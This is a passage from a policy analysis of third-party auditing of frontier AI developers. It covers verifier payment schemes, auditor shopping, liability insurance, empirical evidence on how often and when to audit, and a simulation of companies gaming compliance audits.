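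The government cannot see this directly, so a flat fee would reward good and bad verifiers equally. Bova and colleagues compare two other schemes. Under the bounty, the government pays only for catching unsafe companies. Under what they call vigilant incentives, it always pays the verifier, except when it discovers that the verifier missed unsafe behaviour. With their payment of 1.2 per company, verifiers earn the following:

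| How companies behave | Bounty, good verifier | Bounty, poor verifier | Vigilant, good verifier | Vigilant, poor verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good verifier | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The middle row matters most because a company that behaves safely only under a good verifier leaves that verifier with nothing to catch. Under the bounty, the verifier earns nothing back on its investment, so it does better to stop investing, and the company then becomes unsafe again. A bigger bounty does not solve this. With a bounty of 2, a good verifier would earn 0.2 while companies were always unsafe, but that income would disappear once they began behaving safely under good verifiers. Under vigilant incentives, the good verifier earns a payment for deterring violations, while the poor one loses its payment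 because the company it oversees is unsafe.

Bova and colleagues then simulate 50 verifiers and 50 companies that gradually copy whichever of their peers earn more. Under the bounty, verifiers stop investing and companies behave as if there were no verifiers. Under vigilant incentives, many but not all verifiers invest. This is partly because a poor verifier earns more than a good one once companies are safe out of habit (bottom row of the table), so verifiers grow complacent and companies eventually take advantage. The police in Tsebelis's model relax for much the same reason.

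The scheme works only if the government can discover violations that verifiers miss, so it needs some inspectors of its own. Bova and colleagues accept that regulatory markets complement government monitoring and cannot replace it. Their model also leaves out collusion, since it assumes that verifiers may miss violations but report every one they find.

They also compare the market with a single government regulator that detects violations equally well. The government deters more unsafe behaviour because it never stops investing. They still prefer the market, since the government also slows companies down when the risk is low and society would gain from faster development. The market's advantage is weaker for the risks that frontier audits are meant to address, because in their results excessive regulation stops being an important concern once AI companies can impose large enough harms on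 everyone else.

The FRONTIER Act's rules on revoking licences resemble vigilant incentives. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers good reason to look for weaknesses and report them in writing.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

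The most common objection to private auditing is that developers will choose whichever auditor gives them the least trouble. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result does not prevent this, because a developer can hire a different auditor the next year. LawAI sees developers' freedom to select and pay their verifier as the main design flaw in the current proposals.

Letting developers choose their auditor can do a lot of damage even when most auditors are honest. Suppose that five equally skilled auditors report 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the violations they find. In the running example, with a gain of $10 million and a penalty of $100 million, a developer assigned one at random for each audit complies if the audit rate is above 25%. Deterring a developer that can always pick the most lenient auditor would take an audit rate of 125%, which is impossible. Adding more auditors probably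 makes this worse, since the developer has a wider range to choose from.

Supporters of private auditing reply that a lenient verifier risks its reputation and its licence. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. This threat is powerful, but Andersen lost its business only after Enron's fraud had come to light. A skipped safety test may never come to light, or only through a disaster.

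The threat of losing its licence also gives a verifier more reason to report violations when it has more clients. Suppose a verifier loses a client by reporting that client's violation, but loses its licence, and so all its clients, if it is caught hiding the violation. If it has n equally valuable clients, it does better by reporting when the chance of being caught is above 1/n. That threshold is 20% for a verifier with five clients and 50% for one with two. A verifier with only one client loses all its business whether it reports the violation or is caught hiding it, so the threat of revocation gives it no reason to report.

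The small number of frontier developers, about five, makes it seriously difficult to sustain a competitive market in private verifiers. The more verifiers compete, the fewer clients each has and the less its licence is worth. Regulators may have to choose between a competitive market and verifiers with enough other business to survive losing a client. Verifiers could reduce the problem by also auditing smaller AI companies or doing related work such as security testing, provided they did not sell those other services to the developers they audit.

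A second auditor can raise the chance that a hidden violation is exposed. In 1993 the economists Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée modelled a company that can combine an internal auditor, who may collude with the manager, with an external one, who is honest but costly. A verifier chosen by the developer is like the internal auditor, and an examiner chosen by the government can act as the external one. The government needs to re-examine only a random share of the reports that found no violation, because a verifier that reports a violation is not hiding it.

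If the second examiner finds 80% of hidden violations, the government has to re-examine 25% of clean reports to keep a verifier honest if it has five clients, and 62.5% if it has only two. For five developers with two clean reports each per year, that means an average of 2.5 to 6.25 re-examinations a year, which would cost $7.5 million to about $19 million at an assumed $3 million each. Even the lower figure is three-quarters of the US government testing centre's $10 million budget. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order such checks but would not require any, and verifiers might expect few.

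Lawsuits could also expose lenient verifiers, but the bill rules out most such lawsuits. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, even if it had been careless. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because one catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier and few organisations would accept that risk. Liability limited to a few years' fees would make carelessness expensive without driving verifiers out of the market.

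### Compulsory insurance

LawAI proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer has its own money at stake when it assesses a developer's risks. An insurer that approves a dangerous developer may have to pay for the damage, whereas a verifier would keep its fee.

Suppose a policy covers $1 billion of harm, and a missing safeguard raises the yearly chance of a full claim from 1% to 3%. The insurer's expected loss then rises by $20 million a year, so it has good reason to pay for a thorough audit, and to raise the premium or refuse cover if the safeguard is missing. A developer could still look for a more lenient insurer, but that insurer would lose money on the policy.

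However, the insurer has no financial stake in losses above the policy limit. If the disaster would do $100 billion of harm, the missing safeguard adds $2 billion a year to society's expected loss but still only $20 million to the insurer's. Raising the limit helps only up to the amount insurers have the capital to pay. Since catastrophes are rare, an insurer that underestimates the risk may also collect premiums for many years before discovering its mistake.

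Insurers would also need information they do not yet have. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that insurers cannot tell which models their clients run or whether the controls those clients claim to have exist. The report concerns businesses that use AI, and insurers could more easily demand access from a handful of developers. But cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. The market took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers still never developed a way to verify clients' security, so they priced the risk but did little to reduce it.

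Compulsory insurance would not remove the need for auditors, at least for many years. It could give them a better client, since an insurer that hired the auditor would lose money if the report were too favourable. The developer would still pay for the audit through its premiums, but it could no longer replace the auditor without persuading the insurer.

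## Does auditing more often raise compliance?

In the basic model, more audits deter more violations, whoever carries them out. The model does not show how large the effect is in practice, and the choice between rare and frequent audits depends on the size of that effect. If doubling the number of audits barely changes conduct, a government would do better to raise fines or hire better auditors.

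No published study appears to have measured whether more frequent audits raise compliance at AI developers, and so far there has been little to measure. Illinois will not require yearly audits until 2028, and outside evaluators moved into Anthropic only in October 2026. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares reviews at fixed intervals, after particular events and whenever a company chooses, but it does so by argument, without measuring their effects. The available evidence comes from factories, importers, workplaces, banks and taxpayers.

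Simple comparisons can mislead because inspectors tend to visit the firms they suspect, so the most inspected firms may have the most violations even if every inspection helps. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that estimates can be highly inaccurate even when researchers compare similar workplaces or adjust for known differences. Voluntary reviews of AI developers could make audits look more effective than they are, because a company can commission one when it expects a good result. The most useful studies therefore compare firms whose audit frequency was set by chance or by an arbitrary legal threshold.

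### Extra inspections at the wrong factories

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. According to J-PAL, a research network that supported the experiment, the sample contained 960 high-polluting plants. The researchers randomly assigned 481 to extra inspections, while the regulator treated the other 479 as usual. Each plant in the first group was to receive one visit early in the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average.

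The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues think the visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose.

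An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 100 plants, ten are extreme violators that already receive ten visits a year each, and the other 90 receive none. One extra visit to every plant doubles the total from 100 to 200, but 90 of the new visits go to plants with little pollution to cut. The other ten add little because, if each visit has a 50% chance of catching a violation, ten visits to an extreme violator already catch it 99.9% of the time.

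The Gujarat experiment doubled the number of inspections but did little to raise the audit rate (q in the model) for the violations that caused most of the harm.

The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the way plants were chosen, so it could not separate the two effects alone. Duflo and colleagues separated them with a model in which the regulator receives an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. In their simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model being right, because no group of plants in the experiment received extra inspections chosen by the regulator. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

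### When a finding leads only to a warning

Even an inspection that finds a violation may change little if nothing happens to the violator. Telle (2013), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, studied Norway's environmental agency as it began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods, such as toys and electronics. The agency had hardly enforced these rules before 2007. It listed all roughly 2,000 firms that imported such goods from Asia, grouped them by type, size and potential harm, and drew firms at random from each group.

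The agency sent some firms a letter saying it would audit more importers and might report serious violations to the police. It later audited randomly selected firms, including some that had not received the letter. Telle reports violations at 41% of the firms with the letter and 33% of those without. Adjusting for how the agency drew its sample reduces the gap to two percentage points, and neither gap is statistically significant. The comparison rests on only 327 audits, and the adjusted estimate is still compatible with the letter having lowered the violation rate by up to ten percentage points.

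An actual audit had a much clearer effect. Among firms that the agency had audited the year before, 26% were in violation, compared with 41% of other firms. The violation rate was 28 percentage points lower after a visit by an official, but only 12 points lower after a "self-audit", in which the firm filled in the agency's form itself. Firms audited in both of the previous two years had a violation rate 23 points lower than firms audited in neither, so the second audit seems to have added something, but less than the first.

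Telle's explanation is that the agency usually responded to a violation with a warning and a deadline, and punished only firms that failed to cooperate. A firm that expects this second chance has no reason to comply before an auditor arrives. In the model's terms, the penalty F for a first finding is close to zero, so raising q does not raise compliance. After a warning, the firm faces a real penalty and may also expect another audit. The agency re-audited a large share of the firms it had audited the year before. Harrington's watched group works in much the same way.

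Other explanations also fit the results. Some firms may not have read the letter or believed it. Those that did had little reason for alarm, because the agency carried out about 180 audits a year, which gave the average firm a 9% chance of any audit and a 2% chance of a visit. Audits also taught firms what the rules required. This lowers the cost of complying, and hence the gain from a violation (b), even if the firm expects never to be audited again.

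Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, found a similar pattern in Norwegian enforcement records. Minor violations, which the authorities treated leniently, were common, while serious ones, which carried a credible threat of punishment, were rarer. This supports Telle's explanation, though less strongly than an experiment would, because firms may have had other reasons to avoid serious violations.

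Warnings suit lasting problems that the firm can correct, such as weak security. They are much less useful when a developer skips a safety test before release, because the model is already on sale by the time a warning arrives. Illinois's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation may not deter such a developer much more than a warning would.

### Income that somebody else reports

The probability that an audit finds a violation (d) depends partly on whether the auditor can compare the firm's account with someone else's. A Danish tax experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

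Taxpayers evaded tax on only 0.3% of the income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had reported to the authority. For self-reported income, the figure was 37%, according to the working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the remaining 5% accounted for roughly 87% of the evasion. The true share may be higher, because auditors probably missed some income that no third party had reported.

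The letters led people to report more of their own income, especially when they stated a higher audit probability. Audits in the previous year also raised self-reported income substantially, which Kleven and colleagues attribute to people revising their view of the chance of detection. Telle, citing the same experiment, calls the effects small. The letters stated an audit probability of 50% or 100%, far above normal levels, and a previous audit raised reported income by only about 1% of total income. The two descriptions are more compatible than they seem, because if self-reported income is 5% of total income, an increase worth 1% of the total is a fifth of self-reported income.

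NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes low evasion mainly to third-party reports, which make cheating difficult, rather than to taxpayers' reluctance to cheat. When an employer has already reported a salary, the authority can compare the figures for every taxpayer without ordering an audit. In effect, q and d are both close to 1 for that income, so extra audits can deter little further evasion. They can deter far more where income has no such records, although an auditor may also find that evasion harder to prove.

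The evidence on records is weaker than the evidence on letters and audits. The authority chose at random who received letters and audits, but people's types of income were not random. Shopkeepers may differ from salaried employees in other ways besides the records that others keep about them.

The Norwegian experiment avoids part of this problem because the agency chose at random whether an official or the firm would fill in the form. Officials found violations at 54% of the firms they visited, while only 30% of the firms that audited themselves reported any. Self-audits therefore identified at most 56% of the firms in violation, since officials may have missed some too. Some firms may have misunderstood the rules instead of hiding violations, but the authority needs independent information in either case. Asking a developer to assess itself four times a year would not remove this weakness.

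More pressure from audits can also have unexpected effects. Telle mentions an experiment in Minnesota in which the tax authority told some taxpayers by letter that their chance of an audit had risen. High earners who received the letter reported owing much less tax than high earners who did not.

### A first inspection and a shorter interval

The benefits are clearest in two settings where inspectors visited in person and could often find problems that the firm itself had reason to fix.

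California's safety agency chooses some of its inspections at random among firms in industries with many injuries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones, using records from 1996 to 2006. According to the Department of Labor's review of the study, injuries fell by 9.5% on average after an inspection, and the cost of compensation claims fell by 26%. The study found no effect on sales, employment or firm survival.

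The Department of Labor rates the evidence as moderate rather than high. The researchers did not have the exact list from which the agency drew its random sample, so they used uninspected firms in the same industry and region for comparison. Inspectors could also choose which of the selected firms to visit, which may have made the two groups less alike. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which supports the result.

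Random inspections may have worked better in California than in Gujarat because the California agency selected firms from dangerous industries. The comparison firms had also gone at least two years without an inspection, so the study in effect compares one visit with a long period without any. It does not show what a second or third visit in the same year would add. It also does not measure compliance directly, since a firm can follow every rule and still have accidents.

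*The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010), an observational study of American factories, found a comparable effect. Plants reduced their emissions by 15% on average after an inspection. Reductions were larger in industries where cutting pollution is cheap, as the model predicts when b is small.

The ideal way to learn whether regular audits should be more frequent is to change only the interval between them. A US banking rule comes close to this. It required an examination at least every 12 months, but allowed 18 months for sound banks with assets below a threshold. The threshold was $250 million from 1997 to 2006 and $500 million afterwards. *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Rezende and Wu, 2013) uses this rule to compare very similar banks on either side of the threshold.

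The rule set only a minimum, so supervisors could still examine a small bank every year. The researchers allowed for this with a fuzzy regression discontinuity, which divides the difference in results at the threshold by the difference there in how often banks were actually examined. Because the threshold moved, they could also separate the effect of examinations from other changes that happen when a bank reaches a certain size.

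Banks that faced more frequent examinations lost less on bad loans and earned a higher return on their owners' capital. Sun (2014), who discussed the paper at a conference, pointed out that this implies the banks could have reduced risk and increased profit without the extra examinations, but did not. If so, supervisors helped partly by pointing out poor lending that the owners would have wanted to stop. Such mistakes lose the bank money, so b is negative, and an examination can help without any threat of a penalty.

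The same may be true of workplace safety. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. This estimate is a large extrapolation from 409 workplaces, but it is consistent with the fall in compensation costs. AI developers also make mistakes of this kind, but skipping a safety test that would delay a profitable model is not such a mistake.

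Similarly, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* that fewer examinations made banks' conduct worse. They studied a reduction in supervision that was not a response to how the banks had behaved. The affected institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and became more likely to fail. Failures also cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent institutions.

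### Why the results differ

The table translates the main results into the terms of the basic model.

| Comparison | What more auditing changed | What limited or helped it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, random extra inspections | q, mostly at less polluting plants | Worst polluters already had a high q | Compliance rose slightly |
| Norway, letter announcing more audits | The q that firms expected, if they believed the letter | F was near zero for a first finding | No detectable effect |
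| Norway, audit the year before | Expected q and F; b, through advice | Warned firms faced real penalties | Violation rate of 26%, against 41% |
| California, random inspection | q, after at least two years without a visit among comparison firms | All firms were in dangerous industries | 9.5% fewer injuries |
| US banks, 12 months against 18 | q, and the time until the next examination | Many mistakes had a negative b | Lower loan losses |
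| Denmark, threat of an audit | Expected q, up to 100% | d was low without third-party records, but so was compliance | More self-reported income |

The factors multiply, so raising q helps most when the other factors are reasonably high and the violation is not already under close scrutiny. The comparisons provide little evidence about the reporting probability (r), because government officials did nearly all the inspections and nobody varied the inspectors' independence.

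### From thousands of firms to five developers

There are only about five frontier developers, so auditors can visit all of them every year. Unlike the regulator in Gujarat, they do not have to guess which firms to inspect. But they have time to examine only some of the models, tests and security measures inside each company, so they still have to guess which of these to check.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes one way to choose what to audit. Its audits would check whether people at a developer understand research work that AI systems have automated. Auditors could do only a limited number of audits, and would choose components or experiments that are important or new, or that cover different parts of the organisation. They would also see code changes, experiments, release plans and the allocation of computing power. With this information,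 they could have a much better idea of where to look than the Gujarat regulator had with its factories.

Good targeting matters most when failures are rare, since random samples easily miss them. Auditors who always recognise a failure need 22 random audits for a 90% chance of finding at least one if one component in ten fails, and 114 if one in fifty does.

Suppose an auditor can check 20 of a developer's 100 safety measures each year. Under random selection, q is 20%, just below the 25% needed to deter violations in the running example. Then suppose incident reports and software alerts point to 30 measures, which contain 80% of all violations. If the auditor uses all 20 checks on those 30, the average q for violations rises to 53%.

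A developer that knows which violations leave no warning signs could then commit them safely, since q would be zero. The auditor could reserve five of the 20 checks for a random selection from the other 70 measures. The average q would still be about 41%, but a violation among those 70 would have only a 7% chance of being checked. In the running example, that deters gains below $3 million, much less than the $10 million at stake. Targeting is therefore better at finding existing violations than at deterring a developer that understands how the auditor chooses what to check. More frequent audits would help deter such a developer, provided that they checked measures the other audits did not.

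Auditors of AI developers may find independent records harder to obtain than Danish tax collectors do. A developer usually runs its own tests and keeps its own logs, much like a shopkeeper who reports cash sales. But an outside evaluator may hold the results of its own tests, and a cloud company may know how much computing power the developer used. Where such records exist, auditors could continuously compare them with the developer's account and use their visits to examine decisions that nobody else observed.

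Even frequent audits may not expose deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues conclude from other industries that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They argue that an audit regime must either exclude some kinds of deception from what it promises to find, or give auditors unusually deep access and test thoroughly. For a developer prepared to falsify its records, d may be so low that auditors should improve their methods before they shorten the interval between audits.

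Evidence from large companies is thin and mixed. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares the largest banks in each supervisory district, which receive extra attention because of their rank, with similar banks that do not. The closely supervised banks held less risky loans and were less volatile, yet their growth and profits were no lower. Nuclear power plants are perhaps a closer parallel to frontier developers, since they are few, complex and potentially very dangerous. Telle cites a 1989 study by Feinstein that detected no effect of safety audits on later violations at US plants. Neither study assigned supervision at random, so they do not settle which pattern AI developers would follow.

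The case for moving from no audits to yearly ones is therefore stronger than the case for moving from yearly to quarterly. The Californian and Norwegian results both concern firms that had not been inspected recently, and Norway's second audit seems to have had less effect than its first. The banking study supports shortening the interval, but only down to 12 months. AI developers change faster than small banks, which is a good reason to expect benefits from auditing them more than once a year, but none of these studies tested that.

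Average improvements also matter less when one violation could do enormous harm. A 9.5% fall in injuries prevents many separate accidents, but if the chance of a developer skipping a critical safety test fell by the same proportion, more than nine-tenths of the risk would remain. For such tests, a check before every release offers more protection than auditing more often in general.

### A study that could measure the effect

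Five developers are too few for an experiment that assigns whole companies to different audit intervals. Researchers could assign individual safety measures instead. For each developer, they might list 60 comparable measures and randomly choose 30 for quarterly audits and the other 30 for yearly ones. Staff would know the schedule in advance. Both groups of measures would have the same auditors, depth of checks and penalties.

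After two years, a separate team would examine all 60 measures equally thoroughly, without knowing which had been audited more often. This step is essential because, if researchers only counted the violations that auditors reported along the way, the quarterly group might look worse just from being checked more often.

The study would need about 150 measures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Norway, from 41% to 26%. Five developers with 60 measures each would provide enough for two groups of that size. The study might need more, because measures at the same company share managers and habits and so are not independent. Staff who expect quarterly audits might also take more care with everything they do, which would make the measured difference between the groups smaller than the true effect.

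Researchers could test the role of penalties in the same experiment. A first finding would bring a fine for a random half of the measures in each group and only a warning for the rest. If Telle's explanation is right, quarterly audits should prevent far more violations where a fine is certain. Developers would be unlikely to volunteer for this part, so a law would probably have to authorise it.

Comparing companies on either side of a legal threshold, as Rezende and Wu did with banks, would not work yet because too few companies are close to the revenue threshold in the Illinois law. But a regulator starting a new audit programme can use random assignment from the first year, as Norway's agency did. It could audit every measure at least yearly and choose at random which ones to audit more often, so that the experiment leaves no safeguard unchecked.

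## Does it matter whether the developer knows when the audit will come?

A firm's conduct may depend as much on whether it can predict audits as on how many it faces, but studies of audit frequency mostly count inspections. If auditors come every January, a developer can understaff its security team from February to December, borrow people from other departments for the audit and pass. The audit rate q for this violation is then zero, even though the developer is audited every year, because no audit happens while the team is understaffed.

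### Fixed and random dates compared

Suppose the understaffing saves $2 million a month and the developer restores full staffing for one month around each yearly audit. The developer still saves $22 million a year, and auditors never find the violation, so even an enormous penalty would not deter it.

Now suppose audits come at random, once a year on average, and are equally likely on any day, no matter how recent the last one was. Each audit has a 50% chance of finding the violation, and the auditor reports every finding. The developer then expects to lose half the penalty each year, which is more than the $24 million it saves by violating if the penalty is above $48 million.

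Violations that nobody is hiding last longer when audit dates are random. If audits are T apart on average and each has probability d of finding the violation, it lasts T × (1/d − 1/2) on average under a fixed schedule. With random dates, the average wait for the next audit is T instead of T/2, no matter when the violation starts. Finding the violation takes 1/d audits on average, so it lasts T/d. The wait is longer because random dates leave some long gaps and some short ones, and a violation is more likely to begin in a long gap.

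| Average duration in months, if audits find 50% of violations | Yearly | Half-yearly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |
| One secret date in each period | 18.5 | 9.25 | 4.6 |
| Fully random dates | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fixed dates, violation suspended for each audit | Never found | Never found | Never found |

With fully random dates, auditors would have to come every nine months on average to get back to 18 months, which means a third more audits. At an average of one audit a year, there is a 37% chance that a given year has none.

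Picking one secret date at random each calendar year avoids most of this delay, as the second row shows. But a developer audited in March then knows it won't be audited again until January. The auditor can remove that certainty by keeping a small chance of a second visit that year.

Frequent audits on fixed dates can also deter a developer that can suspend its violation for each audit, because each suspension costs money. Suppose that moving staff around for an audit costs $5 million. With yearly audits, the developer still gains a net $17 million from the violation. With quarterly audits, it saves only $4 million between suspensions, less than each suspension costs, so complying is cheaper.

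### Announcing what auditors will check

Keeping the timing of audits secret works less well when audits are rare. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, explains why with the example of speeding drivers. If a few police officers spread out secretly over a long road, the chance of meeting one is too small to slow anybody down. If the police announce which stretches they patrol, drivers slow down at least there. With enough officers, secrecy works better because drivers slow down everywhere. Lazear was mainly interested in schools, where the same reasoning favours telling pupils who find learning hard exactly what a test will cover.

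In the running example, a developer has 100 safety measures and neglects any whose chance of an audit is below 25%. An auditor with time for 30 secret checks gives each measure a 30% chance, and the developer carries out all 100. If the auditor has time for only 20, the chance falls to 20% and the developer carries out none. If the auditor instead announces which 20 it will check, the developer carries out those 20.

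The auditor can do even better by announcing a pool of 79 measures and secretly choosing 20 of them to check. Each measure then has a 25.3% chance of being checked, which is just enough to secure compliance with all 79. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, use a similar theory to explain why police who want to minimise crime might alternate between ordinary patrols and short periods of intense surveillance.

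These sharp differences arise because the developer gains the same $10 million from every violation in the example. If the gains were spread evenly between zero and $40 million, 20 secret checks and 20 announced ones would each secure 20 measures on average. Secret checks would secure more if most violations gained the developer less than $8 million, the expected loss at an audit rate of 20%. The calculation also treats all measures as equally important. An auditor of a frontier developer would want the announced pool to include the most critical ones, since the developer can safely neglect anything outside it.

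### Incentives and current information

An audit can deter violations, and it can also give a regulator information it needs, such as whether a developer's security is good enough for its next model. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, show that the best timing for an audit depends on which of these purposes it serves.

In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low. It changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. The public learns the firm's quality only when a regulator inspects it, and the firm earns more when its reputation is better. There are no fines. The regulator commits in advance to an inspection policy and wants to get full effort from the firm at the lowest cost.

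A regulator that cares only about deterrence does best to inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection at every moment. A firm slackens whenever an inspection soon is too unlikely, and the regulator wastes money whenever one is more likely than necessary. A constant chance avoids both problems, but it sometimes sends inspectors back to a firm they have just left, when they can learn very little. A regulator that mainly wants information therefore waits until it has become uncertain about the firm again, which makes its inspections predictable.

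When both purposes matter, the best policy combines periodic and random inspections. A firm that has just been inspected is not inspected again for a fixed period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool where each faces a constant chance of inspection. If the regulator does not value the information itself, there is no inspection-free period. If firms have little temptation to slacken, for instance because they care about quality themselves, inspections tend to become entirely periodic. Varas and colleagues give the examples of restaurant hygiene, which inspectors usually check at random, and aircraft, which US rules require airlines to check at regular intervals.

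The holiday from inspections is tolerable partly because quality in the model is persistent, so neglect during the holiday can leave the firm with low quality when inspections resume. This kind of quality resembles a developer's security architecture or the competence of its safety team, which take months to deteriorate and months to repair, more than a monitoring system that someone can switch off and back on before the auditors arrive.

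In other models, the answer also depends on what the work achieves. Ball (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, considers a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Periodic inspections are best if diligent work mainly brings the breakthrough closer, and random ones are best if it mainly delays a breakdown. Safety work at an AI developer is mostly the kind that delays a breakdown.

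*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that predictable inspections achieve the most compliance when the regulator also wants the firm to report its own failures. In the paper's model, inspections stop while the firm is reporting that it does not comply. A government that relies heavily on developers to disclose incidents might therefore benefit less from surprise audits than one that relies on auditors to discover incidents.

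### Air quality on unwatched days

The best evidence that a public schedule changes conduct comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency lets many monitoring sites measure particles in the air on only one day in six. It publishes the calendar before each year begins, so cities and factories know which days count towards the national standard.

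Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. Weather and ordinary business cycles are unlikely explanations because they don't usually follow the six-day monitoring schedule. Zou found no such gap around sites that measured pollution daily, and the gap disappeared where a site closed.

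The gap was small on average but larger when the stakes were high. It was more than 7% in counties whose particle level had exceeded the annual standard in the previous month, and almost zero in counties whose air had recently been clean. Local authorities seem to have contributed to the gap. On days when the monitors were running, they were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy.

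Polluters also need to be able to pause production. Large gaps were more common in areas with many wood-product factories, which typically run at about 60% of capacity and can move work to another day. Doing so would be expensive for coal power plants, which often run around the clock.

The gap around sites that measured every third day was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. This fits the example in which quarterly audits make suspending a violation too expensive. This finding is weaker evidence than the main result because the agency often chose the more frequent schedule for more polluted places, and because Zou found a response at some of these sites when no daily monitor was near.

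Zou considers random dates an obvious remedy but sees practical difficulties. Staff have to collect filters and send them to a laboratory, so somebody must know the dates in advance, and local officials might tell polluters.

### Hospitals during surprise inspections

The main accreditor of US hospitals planned to switch to unannounced inspections in 2006. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, this would let inspectors see hospitals that had not prepared for them. One remaining problem is that everybody notices the inspectors once they arrive.

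Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) later compared elderly and disabled patients admitted during these inspections with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. The sample covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Healthcare Dive reports that across all hospitals, 7.03% of patients admitted in an inspection week died within 30 days, against 7.21% in the other weeks. In major teaching hospitals, the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% during inspections. Adjusted for differences between patients, the fall was 0.38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74.

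Hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual during inspections, which makes it less likely that they improved their figures by turning people away. Barnett and colleagues also found no significant change in the other outcomes they measured, such as infections. In *Under Scrutiny*, Miller reports their explanation that staff were generally more vigilant because inspectors were watching.

The study does not compare surprise inspections with announced ones, so it cannot show which improve care more. But even in a surprise inspection, staff know they are being watched once the inspectors arrive. Care was slightly safer during inspections than in an ordinary week, even though nobody had prepared for them. Auditors who arrive unannounced at an AI developer should therefore start with records from the previous few weeks, before they observe anyone at work.

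### A simulation of companies that game audits

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports on its own compliance while an auditor checks some of the reports. The simulation has 12 rounds, representing six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's rules for large online platforms. In each round the company reports a score between 0 and 1. If the auditor checks that round, it learns the true score and flags the report when the gap between the reported and true scores is too large to be sampling error. For a score near 0.5 based on 1,000 cases, the largest gap allowed is about three percentage points.

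One simulated company adds five points to its score in every round, while another adds them only in rounds when it knows there will be no audit.

| Audit schedule | Company always overstates | Company overstates only when it expects no audit |
|---|---|---|
| One audit | Found after 5 rounds | Never found |
| Every third round | Found after 2 rounds | Never found |
| Four random rounds, dates disclosed | Found after 1.3 rounds on average | Never found |
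| Four random rounds, dates secret | Found after 1.3 rounds on average | Company has to guess the dates; found after 2.1 rounds on average |

Choosing audit dates at random does not help if the company learns them. When the dates were secret, the auditor eventually caught the overstatement in all 30 runs, whether the company guessed or overstated every time. Random dates do slightly better than a regular schedule in the middle column, mostly because the overstatement in this set-up starts in the first round and the regular auditor does not come until the third. If a violation started at a random time, regular audits would catch it sooner than random ones.

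Burnat and Davidson also tried an auditor that starts checking every round once it sees a suspicious gap, much as Harrington's regulator watches a firm after a violation. A company that knew when the regular audits would come never showed a gap on those dates, so the extra audits never began.

The timing of audits made no difference when a company used another trick, basing its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. The smaller sample widened the margin for sampling error to almost ten points, so the company's five-point overstatement passed every audit, and it would have passed even if all 12 rounds had been audited. A rule against reports based on fewer than 500 cases exposed the trick at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest company that had few cases.

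The simulation illustrates these weaknesses but does not show how common they are. Burnat and Davidson wrote the cheating strategies themselves and did not fit the numbers to any real company. The simulated companies have no profits or penalties, so the results cannot show whether a company would choose to cheat. The simulated auditor also always learns the true score, but no auditor of an AI developer can count on that.

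### What an AI developer could suspend

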